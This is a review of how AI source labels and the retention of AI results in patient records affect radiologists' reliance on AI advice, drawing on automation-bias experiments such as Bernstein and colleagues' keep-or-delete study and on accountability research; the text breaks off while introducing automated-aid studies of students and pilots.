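# How labelling and record-keeping cues affect clinicians' reliance on AI advice

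## How AI advice reaches the clinician and the patient's record

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical images, score patients' risk and draft clinical text. The AI output may be a "normal" or "abnormal" verdict, a mark on an image, a score or a paragraph of text. A clinician then decides what to do with it. Someone else decides, usually beforehand, whether the output stays in the patient's file, whether it carries a notice that it came from an AI, and whether a log records the clinician's disagreement. These choices may affect how far clinicians follow the output, including when it is wrong. Direct evidence is scarce. Only one experiment is known to have varied whether AI results were kept, and its analysis included five radiologists. Much of the argument therefore relies on related research, such as studies of people who expect to answer for a decision or of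 mock jurors judging a doctor who overruled an AI system.

Radiology is the largest specialty on the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of AI-enabled medical devices, which passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025 (Elnaeem, 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*).

### From the scanner to the reading screen

After taking a chest X-ray, a radiographer marks the examination complete in the radiology information system (RIS), the software that handles requests, worklists and reports. The image goes to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays medical images. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a British consultation draft of 2026, the "complete" status triggers the AI analysis. A separately hosted AI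 platform then copies the image from PACS, runs its algorithms, and later deletes the copy. Local workflows differ slightly. At Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, the setting of *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, a web service pulls every image from PACS and forwards only X-rays whose file header gives "chest" or "thorax" as the body part.

Once the platform's copy is gone, what remains depends on what the platform sent back and in which format. If the algorithm has marked a possible pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), the platform can return a "secondary capture", a new picture in which the mark is part of the pixels and can't be switched off. Or it can return the mark as a separate object in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and the PACS viewer draws it over the X-ray as a layer. The radiologist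 can hide the layer, but the object stays in the archive until someone removes it.

The College has changed its position on burned-in marks. Its first edition, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows* (2021), called secondary capture "not an acceptable" option. The 2026 draft calls it "currently acceptable" but still prefers structured formats. The draft gives no reason for the change, but limited software support is a likely one. According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), PACS viewers do not uniformly support the structured formats, and some systems still depend on secondary captures. In its draft, the College also warns that trainees cannot "unsee" a burned-in mark, and it favours giving them layers that stay off during the first reading.

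The platform also sends the finding as text, "pneumothorax", to PACS and, separately, to the RIS. The College wants the text stored in the RIS database so that radiologists can sort and filter their worklists by it. A hospital that hides every overlay therefore still has the AI's finding in another system. The radiologist may even see the AI's opinion before opening the image. *Bringing AI to the clinic*, an account of the infrastructure at the university hospital in Utrecht, describes a PACS that accepts a priority score from an algorithm and a short text explaining the score.

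The College asks platforms to send a declaration with each finding, listing the abnormalities the algorithm looked for and stating its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). In 2021 it wanted the declaration stored as a document beside the images in PACS; it now encourages coded data within the study. Some viewers also put a notice on the image. In *AI Results*, Lin and Holler describe one from their own company, Visage Imaging, that shows the algorithm's name and version number and identifies it as a diagnostic aid.

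### From the reading screen to the signed report

The radiologist normally reads the X-ray with the AI output already available, since the College wants the analysis finished before human reading begins. Whether the AI finding enters the report depends partly on the software. Most detection tools show their findings in a separate window, and radiologists have to add them by hand, according to *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*. The report therefore contains nothing about the AI unless the radiologist adds it. Automated reporting includes the AI's results by default. In the liver-fat screening application of *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, the radiologist opens a template and the AI's measurements fill its fields.

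Professional advice on AI-generated content in reports is fairly consistent. *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations*, a white paper from two health-informatics societies, calls it essential that the interpreter curate AI findings before signing and that readers of the report know an algorithm made the observation. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) call for clear identification of AI-generated content and for a named human author who verifies it and takes responsibility for the whole report. Any change made after another person has opened the report needs formal version control, so a sentence about the AI cannot be removed without a record.

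Suppose the radiologist decides that the pneumothorax marked by the AI is a skin fold and reports a normal chest. If the hospital stored a secondary capture, anyone who later opens the study can find a mark on a lung that is clear according to the report, with no explanation of the difference. If the hospital kept no AI output and the report does not mention it, the patient record (the clinical file that colleagues, patients and courts may see) does not show that the radiologist disagreed with the AI.

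A more deliberate option is to record the verdict on the AI's finding explicitly. Kammerer (2025) shows a workflow with a separate step for assessing AI findings, after which the system distributes "signed-off AI results". In his diagram of the workflow without that step, a question mark follows the words "AI results". His slides were for a conference of Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), a body that specifies how hospital systems exchange data. IHE (2025) published the specification for the assessment step in June of that year for trial implementation, so few hospitals can have much experience with it.

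Outputs can also go to an audit log, a technical record kept outside the clinical file for monitoring. The cloud-based liver system added every result to a running database for quality control or research, whatever the radiologist did with the template. A fuller log would also record whether the clinician accepted or rejected each output. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry helps practices monitor how their AI tools perform.

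The signed report finally goes to the patient's portal, along with any sentence in it about the AI. A mark stored only in PACS reaches the patient only if the hospital also releases the images, and a log entry normally does not reach the patient. Practice is unsettled. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026) list the storage of AI results and its medicolegal aspects among the field's emerging topics and challenges in *AI for Radiology*. The vendor ScreenPoint Medical says in *Discussing AI findings in the patient record* (2026) that many providers are still working out their policies on disclosure and retention.

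### Record-keeping cues and labelling cues

Each of these traces can act as a cue to the clinician, and there are two kinds of cue. Record-keeping cues show that the output, or a disagreement with it, will be kept. They concern retention, which means keeping AI output after the decision, either in the patient record or in a separate log. They often also work as accountability cues, which are signs that other people can later see and judge the decision. Labelling cues show where advice came from and how reliable it is. The simplest is the source label, which states whether a piece of advice or text comes from an AI, a human or both. The declaration of sensitivity and specificity is more informative.

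Labelling and record-keeping cues would affect clinicians' reliance on AI advice differently. A label bears on how much weight the advice deserves as evidence. Keeping the advice in the record adds no evidence about the patient, but it changes the possible consequences of a mistake for the clinician, which could make her more or less likely to follow the advice. A radiologist who knows that an AI's mark on a scan will stay in the record may look harder before agreeing with it. She may also go along with a mark she doubts, because a recorded disagreement will look bad if the patient turns out to be ill.

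Real systems tend to combine labelling and record-keeping. For example, a report line reading "AI-detected nodule, reviewed and rejected" is both a label and a record. A mark burned into a secondary capture stays in the archive and also draws the eye each time the image is viewed. If clinicians' behaviour changes after a hospital adopts secondary captures, either effect could be the cause. Keeping AI advice on record can influence only clinicians who know it is kept.

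### Reliance, trust and the four outcomes

Reliance is how far a clinician's decision follows the AI output. Trust is what the clinician says or feels about the output, usually recorded on a rating scale. A clinician may report little trust in an output and still follow it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, cites a survey of 1,041 radiologists and residents in which 37% named stakeholders' lack of trust as a hurdle to adopting AI. That finding is about opinions and doesn't show how often the same people would overrule a correct AI mark.

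Clinicians over-rely on AI when they follow output that is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against, or instead of, one's own reading of the evidence. It is not the only cause of over-reliance, since a radiologist can also reach the AI's wrong answer independently. Elnaeem lists automation bias among the main risks of AI-assisted reporting, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the term to aviation research. Algorithmic aversion is the opposite tendency, in which mistrust leads clinicians to discount good advice.

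In an invented example, an AI system classifies 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal and is right on 900. Without any cue, the clinician follows 95% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones. A "blanket" cue lowers both rates by ten percentage points. A "selective" cue halves the rate for wrong verdicts and lowers the rate for right ones by one percentage point.

| Outcome | No cue | Blanket cue | Selective cue |
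|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician follows | 855 | 765 | 846 |
| AI right, clinician does not follow (under-reliance) | 45 | 135 | 54 |
| AI wrong, clinician follows (over-reliance) | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| AI wrong, clinician does not follow | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| **Correct decisions** | **895** | **815** | **916** |

The blanket cue reduces over-reliance from 60 cases to 50, so it would look like a success in a study that examined only wrong AI verdicts. But it also produces 90 new errors on cases where the AI was right. A cue that lowers reliance therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if the wrong verdicts it stops clinicians from following outnumber the right ones. If the AI is right on a share *p* of cases, and the cue lowers the rate at which clinicians follow it by *a* when it is right and by *b* when it is wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by (1 − *p*)*b*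 − *pa*. With *p* at 90%, *b* has to be more than nine times *a* for the cue to help, and the required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

Some errors are more harmful than others. A false negative is a diseased case read as normal, and a false positive is a healthy case read as abnormal. A hospital might accept many unneeded follow-up scans to avoid one missed cancer. The table also counts agreement with the AI, which overstates the AI's influence because the clinician would have given many of the same answers alone. Measuring that influence requires a comparison with unaided readings.

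### How far wrong advice can pull a reader

The best-known measurement in radiology dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category in BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which guides the next step in a woman's care. In the first ten cases the suggested category was always correct. In the remaining 40 it was wrong 12 times. These are clinicians' decisions, made in an experiment:

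| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with misleading AI suggestions, an inexperienced reader put two or three in the right category, and a very experienced reader five or six. When the false suggestion was too high, inexperienced readers followed it significantly more than both other groups. Suggestions that were too low, which can lead to a missed cancer, misled very experienced readers as much as inexperienced ones, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*.

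Sánchez treats the experiment as a signal, his term for a finding from a single or design-limited study. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for any patient. He thinks the study establishes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. That seems right, and the size is uncertain for another reason too. The comparison is between readings with right suggestions and readings with wrong ones, with no unaided readings, so the drop from about 80% to 20% combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice.

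A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does include the unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations twice, once with AI prompts and once without. The researchers had deliberately chosen a set that contained more AI errors than usual. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The misleading output in these cases was the absence of a mark. A stored image with burned-in marks preserves what the AI flagged, but its failure to flag a cancer can be reconstructed later only if the hospital also kept a record that the algorithm had examined the image and found nothing.

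Dratsch suggested several safeguards in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the Radiological Society of North America's announcement of his results. One was to make sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions, which he said can help decrease automation bias. This is expert opinion, because his experiment did not vary accountability. It also leaves open whether telling radiologists that a hospital will keep the AI's results would decrease the bias.

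## An experiment that told radiologists AI results would be kept or deleted

A group at Brown University and Rhode Island Hospital had already tested a version of Dratsch's suggestion. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions. In two sessions they were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in one that the results would be deleted after each reading. When the AI was wrong, the five radiologists in the analysis made slightly fewer errors, about three fewer in 60 readings, if they believed its results would be deleted.

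### The cover story and the sham AI

The six readers had between one and 14 years of experience. They were colleagues of the researchers, and their initials match those of six of the paper's nine authors, but they did not know the experiment's purpose while reading. Bernstein told them that the study compared several AI programs for chest X-rays and that each session with AI used a different program.

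Atalay, a co-author, made up the AI results by choosing "normal" or "abnormal" for every image, and the radiologists saw the same results in all three AI sessions. Half of the X-rays came from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and half came from patients whose CT scan (a more detailed, cross-sectional X-ray examination) showed no nodule or mass. The sham results were right for 78 images and wrong for 12. Atalay labelled four cancers "normal" and eight healthy cases "abnormal", so the sham AI had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%.

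The radiologists were told that each program had an "area under the curve" above 0.85. This measures how well a test separates diseased from healthy cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented verdicts did exceed that figure, scoring 0.87. The radiologists didn't know how many of the patients had cancer. They were told only that the set contained more disease than usual because all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, which was also part of the cover story.

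Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, each radiologist spoke to Bernstein by video from a normal reading room. For every image, they said aloud whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. Recommending a scan for a healthy patient counted as a false positive, and not recommending one for a patient with cancer counted as a false negative. The results therefore reflect decisions made by clinicians, although no patient's care depended on them.

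To encourage effort, the researchers also said they would compare each radiologist's performance with the others' at the end. They never did, but the radiologists expected it in every session. Even in the deletion session, they spoke their answers to a colleague and believed he would score them. So the experiment doesn't compare radiologists who were accountable for their readings with radiologists who weren't.

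### How the radiologists learned that results would be kept or deleted

The first session was always without AI. In the last, radiologists were told the results would be kept, and they saw a box around the suspicious region. The two middle sessions had no box and differed only in whether radiologists were told the results would be kept or deleted. Three of the five radiologists in the analysis had the "keep" session before the "delete" session, and the other two had the reverse order. Sessions were at least a month apart, and almost four months apart on average. In a trade article about the study, Watts wrongly describes "keep" and "delete" as two separate groups of radiologists.

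The supplement by Bernstein and colleagues gives the wording, which the radiologists received at three points. In the opening instructions for the "delete" session, Bernstein said the company behind the program deletes the AI's feedback, so it would not stay with the patient's file in clinical use. He said the feedback is "there to help you but will be deleted after each read". In the "keep" sessions, he said the company keeps the feedback and added, "we are going to keep your responses as well as the AI feedback".

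He repeated the message while reading out the AI's verdicts. In the "keep" sessions, he introduced the verdicts on several images with "AI in the patient's file says". In the "delete" session, he added for several images that the verdict "won't be saved in the patient's file". The third place the message appeared was a sample of the score sheet he would supposedly use for the evaluation. In the "keep" version, a column showed the AI's verdicts with its mistakes in red. In the "delete" version, every row of that column read "not recorded".

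This is a much stronger cue than a line in a hospital's retention policy. The "keep" message also mentions the radiologist's own answers, so a radiologist in that session could picture a file with both opinions side by side. In the "delete" session, the AI's opinion would be gone, but the instructions didn't mention what would happen to the radiologist's answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of keeping the AI output from the effect of keeping the radiologist's own answer next to it.

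The analysis excluded one of the six radiologists. At the debriefing, this reader reported doubting the cover story and had correctly suspected that the researchers might be interested in the reader's own behaviour. The reader had also not noticed the difference between "keep" and "delete", despite the repetition. Excluding someone who had seen through the deception was reasonable, but it means the published figures cover only people who noticed the cue. If a hospital changed its retention policy, some of its radiologists would never hear of the change, which would make the average effect smaller than in the study.

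### Errors when the AI was wrong

The table shows the radiologists' error rates on the 12 images with wrong AI verdicts, with 95% confidence intervals. The p-values compare each session with the one without AI. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

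| Session | False negatives (4 images with cancer) | p-value | False positives (8 healthy images) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | – | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | – |
| AI kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 0.006 | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 0.01 |
| AI deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 0.009 | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 0.008 |
| AI kept, box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 0.02 | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) | 0.052 |

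Wrong AI results led radiologists to make many more errors in every AI session than in the unaided one. The paper's abstract describes all these increases as significant, although the one for false positives with a box narrowly missed the threshold. Bernstein, Atalay and their co-author Grayson Baird criticised Dratsch's experiment for not including an unaided reading in a letter to the journal *Radiology*, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023).

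The radiologists' unaided results are a flawed baseline, though. After the unaided session, Atalay chose which images would get wrong AI results, and he chose from those the group had read relatively well. Part of that success may have been luck, so the group might have done worse on these images in a second reading even without AI. Unaided, the radiologists missed the four chosen cancers in 2.7% of readings and the other 41 in about 12%. Some of the rise from 2.7% may therefore have nothing to do with the AI, but a return to 12% would still leave most of the rise unexplained.

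The eight healthy images are harder to reconcile with that selection rule. Without AI, the radiologists wanted a CT scan for about half of them, compared with 23% of the other healthy patients. The images were difficult, with crowded vessels or overlapping shadows that could be mistaken for a lesion, and the radiologists were already inclined to make the same mistake as the AI.

None of this affects the comparison between "keep" and "delete", since both sessions used the same images and came after the selection. False positives were 86.0% when the radiologists believed the file would keep the AI's results and 80.5% when they believed it would not (p = 0.03). False negatives were 33.0% and 26.7% respectively, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

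Five radiologists reading eight images make 40 readings, so 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. They made 20 readings on the four cancers, so 6.3 points is about one. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for repeated readings by the same people, so they do not correspond to whole readings (33.0% of 20 would be 6.6). The raw counts could differ from these figures, but probably not by much.

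Surprisingly, a change of two readings in 40 reached significance. A sign test, which is a much cruder method, uses only the readings that changed between the two sessions and calculates how likely coin tosses would be to produce at least as large an imbalance. Two changes in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.5, and it would take six, all in the same direction, to get below 0.05. The published 0.03 therefore depends heavily on the model, and models of this kind can overstate the certainty of a result when the data come from only five people.

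The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The paper reports ten for the error rates alone: six between an AI session and the unaided one, two between "keep" and "delete", and two between box and no box. The researchers tested each against a 0.05 threshold and described no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005, and none of the ten comparisons meets it. Counting only the four comparisons between AI sessions raises the threshold to 0.0125, but the smallest p-value among them is 0.03. However, the researchers had hypothesised the direction of each difference, and both comparisons between "keep" and "delete" went the expected way.

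Even at face value, deletion prevented only a small share of the errors caused by wrong AI results. When the results were kept, wrong ones raised the false negative rate by 30 percentage points and the false positive rate by 35. Deletion reduced these increases by about a fifth and a sixth, respectively. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who believed its results would be deleted still missed cancers almost ten times as often as they had without AI.

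### Errors when the AI was right

The overall effect of deletion also depends on the 78 images that the sham AI got right. The table below shows the percentage of correct decisions the radiologists made on those images, taken from the supplement, and on the 12 it got wrong. The last row estimates the overall percentage by weighting each result by its number of readings.

| Images (number of readings) | No AI | AI deleted, no box | AI kept, no box | AI kept, box |
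|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, AI right (205) | 88.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Healthy, AI right (185) | 77.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| Cancer, AI wrong (20) | 97.3% | 73.3% | 67.0% | 79.3% |
| Healthy, AI wrong (40) | 48.6% | 19.5% | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| **Correct decisions out of 450 (approximate)** | **363** | **384** | **380** | **392** |

"Keep" and "delete" are almost the same in the first two rows, with p-values of 0.98 and 0.99. On these estimates, deletion reduced over-reliance without affecting the use of good advice, like the selective cue in the earlier invented example. The overall gain was about one percentage point.

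When the AI was wrong, deletion lowered the rate at which radiologists followed it by about 5.8 points. But the AI was right on 87% of the images, so the benefit would vanish if deletion also made radiologists reject an extra 0.9% of its correct verdicts, or three or four readings out of 390. A study with five readers can't rule out a loss of this size. A high p-value means only that the study didn't detect a difference, and the confidence interval for correct decisions on cancers in the "delete" session runs from 86.2% to 98.1%.

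Half of the patients in the experiment had cancer. The share is far lower among outpatients in general, so in ordinary practice most of the AI's results would be correct "normals", and the second row of the table would matter much more than the others.

### Why a kept result might attract agreement

Bernstein and colleagues assume that when an AI's opinion is on record, agreeing with it is the legally safe option. Baird told The Brown Daily Herald that a radiologist may have been right to disagree with the AI 100 times, but "that one time is now in the patient's file" and a lawyer can use it. This is the researchers' interpretation of their result. They do not report in the paper having asked the radiologists why they agreed with the AI.

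The legal explanation is plausible, and the data allow some rough checks on it. If the AI calls an X-ray abnormal, the radiologist orders no scan, and the patient turns out to have cancer, the stored verdict is damaging evidence. If the AI calls the X-ray normal and the radiologist orders a scan anyway, the stored disagreement is much less dangerous, because the worst likely outcome is an unnecessary CT. Fear of litigation should therefore increase agreement mainly with "abnormal" verdicts. The estimates don't show that pattern: agreement rose by 5.5 points for wrong "abnormal" verdicts and 6.3 points for wrong "normal" ones. However, the second increase amounts to about one reading, so this is weak evidence against the legal explanation.

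Keeping the results did not raise agreement with the AI's correct verdicts. A reluctance to disagree on the record should have raised it too, because radiologists can't tell which verdicts are wrong. Agreement on cancers was already near 95%, which left little room for a rise. Agreement on healthy patients had some room to rise, but it was one point lower when the results were kept. Perhaps the reluctance matters only when an image leaves the radiologist unsure, and the images with wrong verdicts were chosen to be confusing. The difference on wrong verdicts may also have been due to chance.

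The confidence ratings fit the legal explanation better. On the four cancers that the AI called normal, average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 without AI, 4.4 when the results were kept and 4.6 when they were deleted. Only the 4.6 was significantly higher than the rating without AI. If keeping the results had made them more convincing, one would expect the radiologists to agree with the AI more often and to feel surer. They agreed slightly more often but felt no surer, as people might when they protect themselves by following advice. However, the differences are only a fraction of a point, and the ratings for the eight healthy images show no similar pattern.

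Other explanations don't involve the law. The phrase "AI in the patient's file" may have made the AI's result seem like an established part of the record, so the radiologists gave it more weight as evidence. They also believed that each session used a different company's program, and they may have assumed that a company that kept its results had more confidence in them. In either case, the message would have acted partly as a labelling cue. A radiologist who expects her own answers to be kept may also want them to look consistent with the rest of the file.

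Whether the radiologists sensed the study's purpose is harder to assess, and it matters because people who do sometimes change their behaviour to fit. Every radiologist heard both messages several times from a colleague who had designed the study. One of the six guessed that the researchers were interested in the radiologists' behaviour, and others may have had a vaguer suspicion without mentioning it.

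The order of the sessions probably matters less. Three radiologists had "keep" first and two had "delete" first, so the "delete" readings came slightly later on average. If the radiologists were improving with practice, that would have favoured the "delete" readings only a little.

Bernstein and colleagues name the lack of real consequences as their most important limitation. Nobody could sue the radiologists over these readings, and there was no patient file in which to record the AI's opinion. They argue that the artificial setting probably weakened the effects, which would then be larger in clinical practice. They may be right, but real stakes could also reduce the effects. A radiologist who could be sued over a missed cancer has good reason to examine the image closely whatever the AI reports, and a false "normal" in the file may not protect her if the cancer is visible. Baird later co-authored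 a study of whether jurors do hold a recorded disagreement with the AI against a radiologist, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI when people know that AI makes errors.

Other experiments besides Dratsch's support the finding that wrong advice misleads radiologists. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot study, radiologists made correct decisions 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The finding about deletion has no known replication or larger follow-up with radiologists as of October 2026. Bernstein's more recent work, which he discussed in an interview with AJMC (2026), concerns jurors.

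### The box around the suspicious region

In the final session the researchers drew a thin white box on every image that the sham AI called abnormal. The box covered between a sixth and a quarter of one lung. On images with cancer it surrounded the tumour, and on the eight healthy images it surrounded a patch that could pass for a tumour.

False negatives fell from 33.0% in the "keep" session without boxes to 20.7% with them (p = 0.04), a difference of two to three readings. False positives fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but this change was not significant (p = 0.19). When the AI was right about a cancer, the box also raised correct decisions from 95.1% to 97.8% (p < 0.001).

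The fall in false negatives is odd because the four cancers that account for it were ones the AI had classified as normal, so those images had no box in any session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without boxes. But in the British study of ten breast-screening readers, participants looked less at the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

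A simpler explanation is that the box session always came last. By then the radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time, and for the third time with the same verdicts. They may have remembered some images or become more sceptical of the AI, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the box.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan used a similar sequence in a mammography study published in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software's output. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without heatmaps and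 32 of 180 with them. When they saw it after their own first reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 31 of 180 with them.

In Pesapane's data, the heatmaps roughly halved the influence of wrong advice. But they came last in the sequence, so his study has the same main weakness as the box result. The article's headline, which warns that AI can make an error "more persuasive", could suggest that heatmaps were to blame, but Pesapane's remark was about confident algorithms in general.

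The largest of these experiments, *Care to Explain* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), found no protection against incorrect advice. It tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, on eight chest X-rays each. The physicians looked at each X-ray without AI advice, then saw a simulated AI's diagnosis with one of two kinds of explanation. A "local" explanation put a box around the abnormality, and a "global" one showed similar images from earlier patients. According to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), accuracy with correct advice was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. With incorrect advice, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, which is no evidence of a difference. Boxes also made the physicians quicker to accept the advice, including when it was wrong.

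This doesn't directly contradict Bernstein and colleagues, since the comparison was with another kind of explanation, not with an AI result shown alone. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* comes closer to that comparison. Optometrists saw an AI's diagnosis either alone or with an overlay showing how the software had divided up the image, and made 300 decisions under each condition. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 65 times out of 90 without the overlay and 60 times with it, which was not a significant difference. When the AI was right, they agreed 199 times out of 210 without the overlay but only 174 times with it, so the overlay made them less accurate overall.

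This disagreement may partly reflect what the mark shows. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), explanations helped people when correct AI advice came with accurate explanations and incorrect advice came with inaccurate ones. Accurate explanations attached to wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. A radiologist who inspects a box marked as cancer can dismiss it if it contains only a harmless vessel, but this is much harder if the box contains a real abnormality that the AI has misidentified.

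Bernstein and colleagues did not test a box with deletion, so the closest comparison is between keeping the results with a box and deleting them without one. The false positive rate was 80.5% in both. With the kept box, the false negative rate was lower (20.7% against 26.7%), and radiologists acted correctly on more of the cancers that the AI had found (97.8% against 94.7%). If the box caused these improvements, a hospital could keep the AI's results without causing more errors than if it deleted them. But radiologists may have done better because they were seeing the same images for the fourth time, in which case adding boxes would not help.

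## Experiments that made people answer for their decisions

Dratsch suggested that radiologists who feel accountable would be harder for AI to mislead. Bernstein's experiment gave slight evidence of the opposite, because radiologists followed wrong AI results a little more often when they believed the results would be kept in the patient's file. Psychologists have found both patterns in other settings. Accountability tends to make people think harder when they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and to make them conform when they do. Most of this research tested students or office workers, and none of the experiments described below gave AI advice to clinicians.

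### Careful thought and conformity

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. They write about intelligence analysis, but the studies they list come from many fields. In some, accountability led people to make more realistic probability estimates and take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made people defensive or more easily distracted by information of little diagnostic value.

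In the standard review of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) conclude that only a few specialised kinds of accountability make people think harder. In the most helpful kind, people learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares more about the decision process than the result, and has a legitimate reason for asking.

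An earlier experiment shows how much the audience and the timing matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, and the rest knew that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

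Some participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and others afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving low scores to people who considered only one side of an issue and higher scores to those who weighed several considerations and connected them.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written after giving an opinion |
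|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Being accountable to someone led participants to think in clearly more complex ways only when they didn't know that person's views and had not yet committed to an opinion. Participants who knew the person's views shifted their own opinions towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average opinion was 4.8 with no audience, 5.5 for a liberal audience and 4.4 for a conservative one. This shift appeared only among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion. Those who had already given an opinion thought in simpler terms if they expected to defend it, apparently because they were looking for reasons why they were right.

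These differences in complexity are about half a point or less. The questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that the more complex thinkers would have made fewer mistakes.

A radiologist whose hospital keeps the AI's verdict doesn't know who will read the file, or whether anyone will. But she knows that any later reader will see the AI's opinion next to hers, and she can guess what that reader will think if the AI turns out to have been right. In that respect, her situation is closer to facing an audience whose views she knows. If she commits to her own reading before seeing the AI's verdict, she may defend it instead of deferring to the AI, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This is an extrapolation from experiments on students' political opinions.

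### Answering for the process or for the result

In experiments, people who have to explain how they decided usually do better than people judged on results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which holding people accountable for their process made them search for information more thoroughly and reduced their inclination to keep investing in a failing course of action. One proposed reason is that process accountability causes less stress. People who know a defensible procedure will protect them may think more flexibly than people who fear a bad outcome they can't fully control.

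Two of the exceptions bear on AI advice. In one study that Patil and colleagues cite, accountability for results improved performance on tasks that call for holistic judgement but worsened it on simpler analytical tasks. Reading an X-ray probably involves both kinds of task. In another, people accountable for accuracy were less likely to apply a rule the experimenters had given them, and looked for something better. A clinician under similar pressure might overrule an AI too often.

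Patil and colleagues also doubt that the advantage of process accountability in the laboratory carries over to real organisations. Participants in most of the experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they had to find reasons that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually do know, so they can satisfy an evaluator by following the accepted procedure, even if it is a poor one. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, accountability could lead participants to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate.

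A hospital that buys an AI system and tells clinicians to consult it is strongly hinting that using the system is accepted procedure. Asking a clinician to explain her process may then only encourage her to agree with the AI, since "I followed the AI" is easy to defend.

Patil and colleagues think that small differences in the wording of a request also affect how people respond. They contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", and an invitation to help others understand a view with a demand to defend it. They note that these effects still need more research.

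### Students and pilots with an automated aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether accountability protects people from bad automated advice. Much of their work used a simulated flight task, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Participants use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watch gauges and a map and press buttons when certain events occur. An automated aid announces the events and recommends a response.

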